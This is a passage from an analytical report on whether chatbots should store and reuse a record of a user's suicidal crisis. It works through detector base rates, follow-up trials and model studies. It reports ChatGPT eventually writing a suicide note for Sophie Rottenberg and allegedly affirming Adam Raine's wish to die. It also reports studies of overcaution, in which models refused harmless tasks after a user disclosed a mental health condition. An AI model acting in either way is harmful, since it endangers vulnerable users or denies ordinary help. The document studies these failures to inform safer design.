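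The article discloses that Fazel helped develop some of the tools, but the criticism of the evidence review is fair. That criticism gives little support to a chatbot company that wants to store risk scores, because Seyedsalehi and Fazel oppose using tools before researchers have validated them in new patients and measured their effects.

### What a single flag is worth

A chatbot company's first task is to recognize a crisis in the current conversation, which is easier than forecasting a death but still hard. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a language model mistook a passive remark about death for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. False alarms, which OpenAI acknowledged, can also be a large problem because real crises are rare.

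If 0.15% of 1,000,000 users are at risk, that is 1,500 people. The 0.15% is OpenAI's 2025 figure for users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag nine in ten of the people at risk, and with 99% specificity it would correctly ignore 99 in 100 of everyone else. Both accuracy figures are illustrative.

The detector correctly flags 1,350 people and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are at risk, is 1,350 out of 11,335, or about 12%. With a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%, the upper ends of the ranges in the machine-learning review, the positive predictive value would be 2.4%.

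A second signal can change this a great deal. Suppose the company requires one that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of the first's.

| | Users | Flagged by the first signal | Flagged by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At risk | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,215 |
| Not at risk | 998,500 | 9,985 | about 100 |
| Positive predictive value | | about 12% | about 92% |

Requiring both signals means the company misses 285 people at risk instead of 150. Real signals are also seldom independent. A novelist writing about suicide may set off the detector on Monday and again on Wednesday for the same reason. If a fifth of the people wrongly flagged were novelists, worried friends and others who would always set off the second signal too, the positive predictive value after both signals would be about 37%, not 92%. Running a similar model over the same conversation would add even less,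 since it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Thursday's question about the dog is closer to a separate signal, because it concerns something the woman does rather than another mention of death. But it is much weaker than the second signal in the table, and it comes three days late.

### Combining the fast and slow time scales

A simple formula can put these pieces together. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that a user is at risk at time *t* after the detector flags them:

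*p*(*t*) = 0.15% + 10% × (½)^(*t* / 12 hours) + 2% × (½)^(*t* / 180 days)

The 0.15% is the ordinary rate among all users. The 10% stands for the immediate crisis and halves every 12 hours. The 2% stands for the longer-lasting vulnerability and halves every 180 days. At the start, the three add up to about 12%, the positive predictive value from the example.

By Thursday, 72 hours later, the fast part has halved six times, to less than 0.2%. The slow part has barely changed, so the total is about 2.3%. After six months the fast part has vanished and the slow part is 1%, for a total of about 1.2%. Most of the fall happens before Thursday, and at six months the chance is still nearly eight times the ordinary rate.

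The old flag and the new question about rehoming the dog are both weak evidence, but together they are worth noticing. Suppose people at risk are five times as likely as others to ask about rehoming a pet. A 2.3% chance is odds of about 1 to 43. Multiplying by five gives 5 to 43, or a chance of about 10%. Without any memory of Monday, the same question would raise the chance from 0.15% to only about 0.75%.

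The numbers are illustrative. The 12-hour half-life lies between the two or three hours for which intent stayed informative and the 20 hours for desire. Doubling it would raise Thursday's figure, before the question about the dog, from 2.3% to 3.4%. The 180-day half-life is closer to a guess, and cutting it to 60 days would lower the chance after six months from 1.2% to 0.4%. A single slow half-life is probably too simple, because suicide rates in hospital data fall quickly over the first months and much more slowly afterwards.

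The formula also leaves out the most important thing the woman wrote, that she had a date in mind. If the date was Saturday, the danger may be greater on Thursday than on Monday, even if her feelings have weakened. A plan with a date matters more as the date approaches. Once the date has passed, a chatbot would need to find out what happened before it could treat the plan as no longer relevant.

### What to store

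A label such as "high risk" starts to become inaccurate within hours. Adding a date helps, as does a review date like those that may accompany risk flags in clinical records, but a dated statement of what the user said is much more useful.

The 12% in the example is an average over everyone the detector flagged, including thousands of people who were never in danger. Someone who read the woman's own words would estimate a much higher risk, say 90% on Monday, with 75 points in the fast part and 15 in the slow part. The formula then gives about 16% on Thursday, and the question about the dog raises that to roughly 50%. A system that stored only a label would not have kept the evidence for starting at 90%.

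NHS England similarly advises clinicians to state their concerns to each other clearly and with a timeframe, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today." Anyone who reads that sentence a week later can see that the concern was about a particular day.

Other details stay informative for longer. If she writes that she feels worst when she drinks, or that talking to her sister helps, this may still be true in six months, just as Jamil's brother is likely to go on mattering to him. Such details could be more useful in a later crisis than any estimate of how much danger she was in on Monday. They are also more personal, and software should not guess at them. It makes little sense to set one retention period for all this information, because the date she had in mind matters intensely but only for a short time.

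### When weak evidence is enough

One could object that this uncertainty matters little if the chatbot responds gently. It can ask the user in one sentence how she has been since Monday. If she is fine, she can say so and go back to finding a home for the dog.

Health economics supports part of this objection. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*, a review of US practice, reports that safety planning and follow-up phone calls can be cost-effective when as few as 1% of the people flagged are at risk. For more intensive therapy, the threshold is about 2%. Thursday's illustrative 10% is well above both. The English guidance also does not rule out acting on weak evidence. NICE's main worry is that clinicians will use a low score to withhold care, not that they will offer a little extra care to someone who may not need it.

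The right threshold depends on the response. At a threshold of 10%, nine people who are not at risk get the response for every one who is. The response is worth giving if the good it does that one person outweighs the harm it does the other nine. A kind question probably passes this test if it does any good at all. Alerting a relative, calling the police or refusing to help rehome the dog would not.

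But keeping a record can do harm even when the response it prompts does little. A chatbot could ask anyone who is giving up a pet how they are coping, without any memory of earlier conversations. Memory lets it ask the woman more directly and persist if her answer is evasive. That advantage has to justify keeping a record on everyone the detector flags, including, in the example, nearly 10,000 people who were never at risk.

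The 1% threshold also sets almost no limit on how long to remember. Six months later, the illustrative chance is still about 1.2%, so by that standard alone the chatbot would be justified in asking about suicide while she is writing her cover letter. But the threshold comes from research on safety planning and follow-up calls in primary care, and it doesn't account for how she might feel if she asked for help with a job application and was asked about her crisis.

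## The argument from continuity of care

Clinicians don't treat a suicidal crisis as finished when the conversation about it ends. NHS England expects mental health services to follow people up within 72 hours of their leaving a psychiatric hospital, which is about the gap between the woman's message on Monday evening and her question about the dog. The usual reason is continuity of care, in which each contact builds on what earlier contacts established. Applied to chatbots, the argument runs like this:

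1. An earlier crisis changes what a good later reply is.
2. People often do not mention the crisis again.
3. A chatbot that carries the crisis forward gives better replies.
4. No less intrusive means does as well.
5. So some carrying forward is justified.

The conclusion is modest, since "some" could mean a one-line note that expires after a week. But it also requires that the better replies be worth the harm of keeping the record, a premise people tend to leave unstated. The third premise is about how models behave, so only tests on models can settle it. Clinical evidence is mainly relevant to the other premises.

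### Whether the crisis still matters, and whether people mention it

The first premise is easy to accept for Thursday, when a good answer about the dog would include asking how the woman has been since Monday. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist interviewed in MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), says she would talk about the suicidal thoughts first with someone she knew to be suicidal. She would ask what the thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before it.

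The premise is weaker after six months because old signals lose much of their value as evidence. By then, the best help with a cover letter may be the same help anyone else would get.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from people whom clinicians had asked directly. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies and found that only about 41% of people who died by suicide had reported suicidal thoughts when asked. Some of the others probably had no such thoughts at the time. But Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, studied people who died by suicide in hospital or just after leaving it, when staff already had reason to worry. Where the records covered the patient's last conversation about suicide, 78% had denied thinking about it. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It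 Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, write from their own psychiatric practice that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

People may return to the subject of a crisis more freely with a chatbot, though, because it can't send them to hospital as a clinician can. If so, the current conversation would often contain all the warning the chatbot needs. Nobody appears to have measured how many users who disclose a crisis to a chatbot raise it again in a later chat.

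### What follow-up achieves

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) is the best-known trial of follow-up. It studied 843 people who had been admitted to San Francisco hospitals because they were depressed or suicidal, and who had refused further treatment by a month after discharge. About half, chosen at random, received short letters for five years, monthly at first and then less often. Staff wrote that they hoped things were going well and would be glad to hear back, without asking for anything or mentioning suicide.

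Over the first two years, 1.8% of the people who received letters died by suicide, compared with 3.5% of those who did not. That is a large difference for such a simple intervention, but it rests on about two dozen deaths. By the end of five years the rates were 3.9% and 4.6%, and by year 14 the researchers saw no difference.

Later trials of "caring contacts", as researchers now call such messages, have given mixed results. In Australia, Carter, Clover and colleagues (2005) sent eight postcards over a year to people a hospital had treated for self-harm. *Postcards from the EDge* reports that 15.1% of the postcard group returned to hospital after further self-harm, against 17.3% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the postcard group had 101 readmissions and the control group 192, so the cards may mainly have helped people who would otherwise have come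 back repeatedly.

*Postcards in Persia* (Hassanian-Moghaddam, Sarjami and colleagues, 2011) reports a more encouraging result from Iran, where 3.0% of people who received postcards attempted suicide within a year, compared with 5.1% of those who did not. *Postcard intervention for repeat self-harm* (Beautrais, Gibb and colleagues, 2010) reports no effect in New Zealand after adjusting for differences in earlier self-harm.

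Text messages are closer to a chatbot. In a trial reported by Comtois, Kerbrat and colleagues in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2019, 658 US soldiers and Marines received either standard care alone or standard care plus 11 caring texts over a year. The texts made no significant difference to the main outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and crises that led to hospital admission or medical evacuation. In the text group, 9% attempted suicide, against 15% of the others, but this was a secondary outcome, and it is a weak basis for policy without a significant effect on the main ones.

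Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate trials, had broadly similar results. Milner, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards*, found about a third fewer episodes of self-harm or attempted suicide per person, but no clear fall in the number of people who had an episode or who died. Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues (2023), in *Caring Contacts for Suicide Prevention*, found fewer suicide attempts after one year and no effect on deaths. Suicide is rare even in these groups, so the trials could have missed a real effect on deaths.

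Safety planning with follow-up calls involves more work. A safety plan is a short written list of warning signs, coping steps and people to contact. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) compared two groups of suicidal patients at US veterans' emergency departments. At five departments, staff made a plan with each of 1,186 patients and then telephoned them. Four other departments gave 454 patients usual care. The first call came within 72 hours. Callers asked about current risk, went over the plan and helped the patient get into treatment, and they kept calling weekly until the patient had started treatment or wanted no more calls.

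Over six months, 3.0% of patients who received plans and calls showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% of those who didn't. If the program caused the whole difference, staff would have to provide it to about 44 patients to prevent one from showing suicidal behavior. The study wasn't randomized, so differences between the hospitals may account for some of the gap. Patients who received plans and calls were also about twice as likely to attend outpatient mental health care, which may explain part of the difference.

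Doupnik, Rudd and colleagues (2020) reviewed 14 studies, with 4,270 patients, of brief interventions in emergency departments and similar settings, such as safety planning, follow-up contacts and help with arranging care. The interventions reduced the odds of a later suicide attempt by about 31%. If 10% of a group would otherwise have made an attempt, about 7% would do so after an intervention. Patients who received the interventions had three times the odds of getting to follow-up care, but their symptoms of depression did not clearly improve.

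Knowing that a patient is at risk does not seem to prevent suicide attempts without further care. Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, followed 1,376 suicidal patients at eight US hospitals as the hospitals changed their practice in stages. Under usual care, 22.9% attempted suicide within a year. When staff began screening every patient for suicide risk, the figure was 21.5%, no real improvement. It fell to 18.3% only when the hospitals added a further assessment, a safety plan and a series of phone calls.

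Reaching out can also fail or backfire. In 2022, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on a trial with almost 19,000 outpatients who had indicated frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. One group was offered regular check-ins, mostly by online message, with help getting care. Another was offered a short online course in coping skills, with support from a coach. Over 18 months, 3.1% of people with usual care harmed themselves, compared with 3.3% of those offered check-ins and 3.9% of those offered the course. The difference for check-ins is negligible, but the difference for the course suggests that it did harm, and nobody is sure why. Of all these trials, this one most resembles what a chatbot company could do, since the researchers found people through something they had typed and contacted them mainly online.

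### Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine

Two deaths have shaped public discussion of what chatbots should do when a user is suicidal. The facts of the first case come mainly from the family and a chat log, and many facts of the second are disputed.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had been seeing a therapist, who did not know that she was suicidal. Five months after her death, her family discovered that she had confided in ChatGPT for months, according to her mother's *New York Times* essay (copied in the AI Incident Database). She had given it a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. The log runs to nearly 1,800 pages, much of it mundane, such as requests for recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy.

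She also told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. It praised her for sharing them, then advised her to seek professional help, contact the 988 crisis line and make a safety plan listing her triggers, coping strategies and emergency contacts. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, thinks the long bulleted advice was easy to ignore. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her but agreed the third time.

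In Hepburn's interview *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, Reiley says that Sophie told ChatGPT she would end her life after Thanksgiving. In mid-December, Sophie phoned her parents and said she had considered suicide, then persuaded them that the moment had passed. She died about seven weeks later. Her parents remembered the warning, but she was still able to reassure them. The date she gave ChatGPT had also passed, so a system that deleted its note after that date would have deleted it too early.

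It isn't clear how much ChatGPT could draw on from earlier chats when it answered Sophie. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, says ChatGPT responded to what Sophie asked for and not to the state she was in, and never explored why she would not tell her therapist. Better memory might have made it easier to return to that question, but ChatGPT could have asked it when the subject first came up.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* includes two allegations about memory that seem to conflict but could both be true. The parents allege that ChatGPT's memory feature, on by default, built a detailed psychological profile of their son and used it to keep him engaged. They also allege that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore the accumulated evidence that he was suicidal and to assume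 innocent intent at each new interaction. In this report's terms, they are describing a product with plenty of personalization memory and no safety memory.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. The weekly number rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. Yet the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. If that is right, the image was scored without regard to months of earlier flags, which safety memory could include in the assessment.

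Adam's parents also allege in their complaint that, in his final exchange with ChatGPT, it mentioned a date he had earlier given for his suicide and then described his wish to die in approving terms. It is unclear whether ChatGPT took the date from stored memory or from the same conversation. Either way, on their account it had the most important fact available and still gave a terrible reply, which counts against expecting much from memory alone.

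OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In its answer to his family's complaint, summarized in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It adds that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and been ignored. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the filing also cites his statements about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT. According to an account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company also blames misuse, saying that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selectively from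 the chats.

OpenAI's answer may help its legal defense, but it also supports the first premise. If someone says he has asked for help and nobody listened, telling him again to reach out is no longer a good reply. He needs help finding a person who will respond, and a chatbot can offer that only if it takes into account what happened after its earlier advice.

No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among the ChatGPT cases in a petition for coordination, and San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated litigation. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more and that the litigation could last years. In August, Schulman appointed lead lawyers for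 the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, filed in October, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to become part of the coordinated litigation. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that week, mainly over its claims about safety.

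### Why the trials may not transfer

The trials tested the effect of contacting patients, but the argument for chatbots depends on the benefit of remembering a crisis. No trial compared callers who knew about the patient's crisis with callers who did not. The San Francisco hospitals needed records to write to their patients, but the letters required little more than a name, an address and the fact of a hospital stay. The woman who opens a new chat on Thursday has already made contact, and the trials don't show how much better that contact would be if the chatbot knew about Monday.

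In the trials, the service also contacted people first, with letters and calls that reached those who would never have got in touch themselves. ChatGPT's safety summaries work only if the user comes back, so the note can't help the woman if she stays away on Thursday because she is worse.

The people making contact had training, duties and somewhere to send a patient. A nurse who hears on the phone that someone is in danger can arrange an appointment or an ambulance, and a colleague will usually take over responsibility if the nurse goes home. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone intending suicide needs to reach a person trained to assess risk and get them into care, and that chatbots do not make that connection. She would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature notifies a person,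 but that person may not know what to do.

One reply is that many users have no nurse. If the woman has told nobody else, the choice on Thursday is between a chatbot that remembers Monday and one that does not, and saying that a clinician would be better than either doesn't help. It would be unfair to dismiss this reply, since even Sophie Rottenberg, who had a therapist and attentive parents, kept most of what she was going through from them.

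Reiley draws a different lesson from her daughter's case. She believes that if Sophie hadn't had ChatGPT, more of her distress would have shown in her relationships with real people. Nobody can know whether Reiley is right, but if she is, a chatbot that remembers could make things worse by making it even easier to keep distress secret from others. The reply is therefore strongest where the chatbot uses its memory to involve other people. If the woman had mentioned her sister on Monday, the chatbot could ask on Thursday whether they had managed to talk, and if not, what had got in the way. Asking this takes no clinical authority, although no trial has shown that it works.

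### Asking again

The fourth premise fails if something less intrusive than a stored record works as well. The simplest alternative is for the chatbot to ask about suicidal thoughts in every new conversation. It would then need no memory of Monday's conversation, and the woman's answer on Thursday would be more current than any note.

Asking people about suicide does not seem to make them consider it. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts. But at OpenAI's 2025 rate of 0.15%, a chatbot would have to question about 667 users in a week to reach one who was showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most would soon learn to dismiss the question without reading it, and the one who needed it might do the same.

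A chatbot could keep no record and check on users only when a request hints at danger, as Thursday's does. On the illustrative figures used earlier, it would question about 133 people for each one at risk, compared with about ten if it remembered an earlier flag. It is debatable whether sparing the others an odd question justifies keeping a record, because a light question such as "Is everything all right?" is a very small burden.

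Asking again has one clear advantage in that it works wherever the user turns up. Wilcox notes that someone can get around Trusted Contact by using a different account, and the same is true of any memory tied to an account.

Even a simple crisis banner may need a little memory to avoid annoying users. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that after a user sees the banner, it will not appear again for about two hours. The software presumably has to record when it last showed the banner, but that record is very small and could be deleted within hours.

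### A plan the user keeps

The other candidate is a safety plan that stays with the user. Claude's crisis banner can now offer one through Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. The user completes the plan one step at a time, in about five minutes, and decides what to include. Besides the usual contents of a safety plan, it covers ways to make the user's surroundings safer. Koko doesn't require an account, and Anthropic sends it no information about the user or the conversation.

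This is much less intrusive than a safety summary, because the woman would write the plan herself, know what was in it and be able to throw it away. There is also some evidence that plans help. Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 97 suicidal US soldiers either to write a crisis plan on a card with a clinician or to agree to a "contract for safety", a promise not to harm themselves. Over six months, about 5% of those with a plan attempted suicide, compared with 19% of the others. Before their paper on suicidal thoughts over time, Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies of safety planning and similar methods and found about 43% less suicidal behavior, but no effect on suicidal thoughts.

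In research like this, people generally made the plan with a trained person, and some also had follow-up calls. A plan that someone fills in alone in five minutes could be less effective. Anthropic advises making a plan when feeling steadier, so Monday evening may be the wrong time. Sophie Rottenberg's log shows that a chatbot's recommendation alone can achieve little. ChatGPT gave her the headings for a safety plan, but she still had to fill them in, and nobody called three days later to check whether she had.

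A plan also does a different job from memory. It helps the woman recognize that she is in danger and decide what to do, provided she looks at it. The chatbot can't see the plan, so its answer about the dog doesn't change. If she has stopped wanting to be safe, she has little reason to open the plan, which is when a question from outside would matter most.

She could close part of this gap by giving the chatbot some of the plan. Once she felt steadier, she might save an instruction such as "If I start giving things away, ask me how I'm doing and remind me to call my sister." The chatbot would then remember her own warning sign in her own words, rather than a program's judgment of her state of mind. This works only if she writes the instruction before she asks about the dog. She may not have done so by the Thursday after a first crisis, and a short-lived note about Monday is easiest to justify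 as necessary in those few days.

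## Whether models use a remembered crisis well

A note about Monday is worth keeping only if it improves the chatbot's reply on Thursday. The chatbot might under-use the note by treating the question about the dog as an ordinary one, or over-use it by letting it affect a request unrelated to the crisis, such as the cover letter six months later. An easy fix for one problem can make the other worse, so a convincing test has to measure both.

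### OpenAI's tests of safety summaries

OpenAI tested its safety summaries on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and counted how often ChatGPT gave the safe reply the company intended. When the signs of risk were in separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvements were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others.

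These look like large gains, but OpenAI has not published the rates behind them. A relative improvement of 39% could take ChatGPT from 70% safe replies to 97%, or from 20% to 28%, which would still leave most replies unsafe. The update also combined the notes with new training in how to use them, and the figures don't separate the effects of the two. It is also unclear whether the tests included a request like Thursday's, where refusing or redirecting would be the wrong reply.

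The notes themselves scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality, across more than 4,000 evaluations. A factuality average of about 4.34 could mean that two thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that five in six scored 5 and the sixth scored 1. The first case would be tolerable if the lost points reflected clumsy wording. The difference matters a great deal when a note concerns a date that someone has named for ending her life.

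OpenAI's only reported evidence on over-use of the notes is that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them in everyday chats. This is reassuring about typical replies, but it is weak evidence about rare bad ones. If a note spoiled one ordinary reply in 100, the average preference would hardly change, but a user who sent 20 requests a day would get about six spoiled replies a month. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to publish how often ChatGPT becomes needlessly cautious when someone with a note asks for something harmless.

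### A simulated crisis and the sessions after it

Min and colleagues studied how a chatbot with memory treats someone after a crisis. To avoid exposing people in danger to an untested system, they built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people, each covering at least six months. They varied each person's tone and knowledge of health to produce 1,584 simulated users. One language model played the user and another, Gemma 4-31B, played the assistant, over 60 sessions.

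The early sessions dealt with everyday matters from the real histories. At session 30, the researchers inserted a scripted crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In one version of the simulation, the user never mentioned it again. In another, the user came back to it between one and three times, and the software picked a script for each return at random:

- With a probability of 50%, the user reflected on the crisis, asked for a next step and committed to it.
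- With a probability of 20%, the user showed strong distress and then disengaged.
- With a probability of 20%, the user felt both progress and hopelessness.
- With a probability of 10%, the user claimed to be fine but still showed signs of distress.

A third version had no crisis at all. Running every simulated user through each type of crisis in each version gave 14,256 simulations.

The researchers worked with three clinicians to define good timing and good content. They sorted advice by whether it helped the user get through the moment, connected them to continuing support, or helped them sustain longer-term change, and compared the type of advice with how far the user had recovered. Recommending a course of therapy to someone still struggling to stay safe would be too early, unless they had asked about it, while offering only breathing exercises to someone ready to make plans would be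 too late.

After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same conversations. The researchers matched these stretches for type of topic and stage of recovery. The rate was higher after a crisis for all 22 people. For suicidal thoughts alone, the gap was narrower, at 6.5% against 3.2%. The paper also gives much higher overall rates of premature advice, between 15% and 21%, and doesn't explain the difference, so the comparison is more useful than the absolute numbers. The assistant gave premature advice most often when users had stalled and least often when they claimed to be fine.

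The assistant showed less sign of dwelling too long on a suicidal crisis. About 20% of the time, its advice lagged behind users who were ready to move on, compared with 17% in the calm stretches, a difference that could be due to chance. After an anxiety crisis, the difference was clear, at 26% compared with 12%. This is modestly encouraging for the woman applying for a job, although 60 simulated sessions can't fully represent six months.

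The assistant left out useful things far more often than it gave bad advice. Less than 2% of sessions contained anything the clinicians considered unproductive. But after a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, support that the clinicians expected was missing from 59% of sessions in which the user did not return to the crisis and 31% of those in which the user did. The support most often missing was follow-up and help planning what to do next.

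The study doesn't establish that the assistant forgot the crisis unless the user reminded it. The software drew its summaries of past sessions from the latest 15, and about 30 sessions followed the crisis. In the later ones, the assistant could have learned of the crisis only from stored facts or notes on particular topics, and the paper doesn't report how often it did. It is also unclear how many ordinary sessions the 59% covers. If it includes requests for recipes weeks later, the assistant may sometimes have been right not to mention the crisis.

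The lower figure of 31% is even weaker evidence about memory, because every scripted return began with the user mentioning the earlier crisis, so the assistant could respond to that message without using memory. If anything, the result suggests that a chatbot with memory still does better when the user raises the subject herself. That is a problem for an argument that relies on memory to help people who don't raise it.

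The study also cannot show whether memory helped, because the assistant had it in every simulation, including those without a crisis. An appendix compares two memory systems, but each ran with a different model, and the test used only one simulated user over 30 sessions. Gemma made 13 recommendations, of which three followed from something in its memory at the time and two contradicted its memory. ChatGPT 5.4-mini made 56, of which two followed from its memory and two contradicted it. Most of the advice from both models had no clear connection to what was in memory.

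The main results also come from a single assistant model and simulated people, and a language model did the labeling. Human annotators agreed with its labels for the type of advice about 71% of the time. Min and colleagues did not measure anyone's safety or wellbeing, and they caution that simulations are better at showing what a chatbot would do than what a person would.

*MACBT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a tool with and without memory. The tool helps clinicians provide cognitive behavioral therapy, and its memory records a patient's habitual errors of thinking, how severe they are and which techniques have helped. Adding this memory raised the rated quality of sessions by 12.6%. The patients were simulated, GPT-4 gave the ratings, and the study was not about crises, so it is weak support for remembering a crisis. It adds a little support for recording what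 has helped someone.

### Recognizing risk is not the same as replying well

An earlier section described a system that would keep only a dated label such as "suicide risk, high". In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They gave eight language models social media posts about suicide or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Each model answered every post under four conditions: with no help, with labels describing the post, with a response guide the researchers developed with clinicians, and with both the labels and the guide. Another model then checked the replies for refusals and for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information.

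The labels made models more likely to engage but did not make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, labels cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B refused or deflected from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Three other models became significantly worse on these posts, and none became significantly better. On a different set of posts, labels roughly halved how often Gemma-3-27B ignored the person's distress, but the share of its replies containing inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. The inaccuracies included references to support services that weren't credible and inappropriate advice to escalate.

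The response guide worked much better. When models had both the guide and the labels, only 2% to 3% of their replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, and the guide alone produced most of the improvement. However, the checklist of faults came from earlier work by the same lead author and may favor the behavior the guide recommends. Most of the models were also small or old by late 2026 standards, and the labels described the post the model was answering, not an earlier conversation.

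Even so, the result is evidence against storing only a risk label. If the chatbot's only record on Thursday was that the woman had been at high risk, it might answer her question about the dog with a page of emergency advice. It also has to be able to judge what reply is proportionate. OpenAI's decision to train ChatGPT to use its notes was therefore sensible, although the published tests don't show how well the training worked for requests like hers.

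Accumulating signs of risk can also make a model more distant. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each message revealed another risk factor, such as hopelessness, a stressful event or a past suicide attempt, and the order varied between clients. The therapists then judged 829 of the model's replies.

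As the risk factors accumulated, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk but less likely to invite the client to keep talking. Only 14% of all replies included such an invitation. When a message disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, but it named a specific source of help in only 41% of replies.

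A memory note gives the model a sign of risk before the user has typed anything. If other models behave like OLMo, the woman might get a sympathetic but closed reply on Thursday because of what she wrote on Monday. This is speculative, since Judd and colleagues tested one model, now old, within single conversations.

People also disagree about how much a chatbot should encourage someone to keep talking. The therapists' criteria treat an invitation to continue as part of a good reply. Common Sense Media's *Claude*, an assessment of the chatbot's suitability for teenagers, criticizes it for asking follow-up questions in the vast majority of exchanges and says sensitive conversations about mental health should move quickly toward human care. On Thursday the two views are fairly easy to reconcile. The chatbot could ask the woman how she has been since Monday, then use her answer to help her reach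 her sister or a crisis line. It would be harder to satisfy both if she wanted to talk to the chatbot for three hours.

### Users with a known history

A chatbot can over-use the memory of a crisis without mentioning it, by refusing more requests, giving more timid advice or misjudging what the user is feeling. This is much harder to notice than an obvious case, such as bringing up suicide in a conversation about a job.

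*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested how a disclosure of mental illness affects AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The tasks included harmless versions of tasks from a benchmark for dangerous behavior. Some prompts began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and films. Others added "I have a mental health condition" to the same biography.

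| Model | Harmless tasks refused: no biography | With biography | With biography and disclosure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

For Opus and Haiku, more than half of the increase came from the biography, before any mention of mental health. The disclosure usually had a modest additional effect, which was not always statistically significant. In a smaller check, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so the models may have been reacting to mental health in particular. Safety training may have taught them to treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and become more careful, and Yildirim doesn't claim that the reaction was stigma.

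The refusal matters more to the user than the reason for it. Models would probably refuse to write a cover letter much less often than they refuse harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, because those tasks are more likely to look suspicious. But a model could show a similar, milder shift, for example by suggesting that the woman consider a less stressful job.

Models can also misread emotions when they know more about the user. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In a typical question, the model has to say what Kevin probably feels when he unexpectedly learns he will be promoted. The answer shouldn't depend on who is asking, and the researchers removed questions where human reviewers thought it might. They then added a profile of the user to the model's instructions, as a memory system might.

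Adding the profile changed accuracy significantly in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% with no profile, 80% when the profile described someone with money and connections, and 77% when it described someone facing hardship. The study shows that irrelevant information can make answers worse, and that the loss may be larger for people who are already badly off. The profiles varied social advantage, not mental health, so the study doesn't show how remembering a suicidal crisis would affect accuracy.

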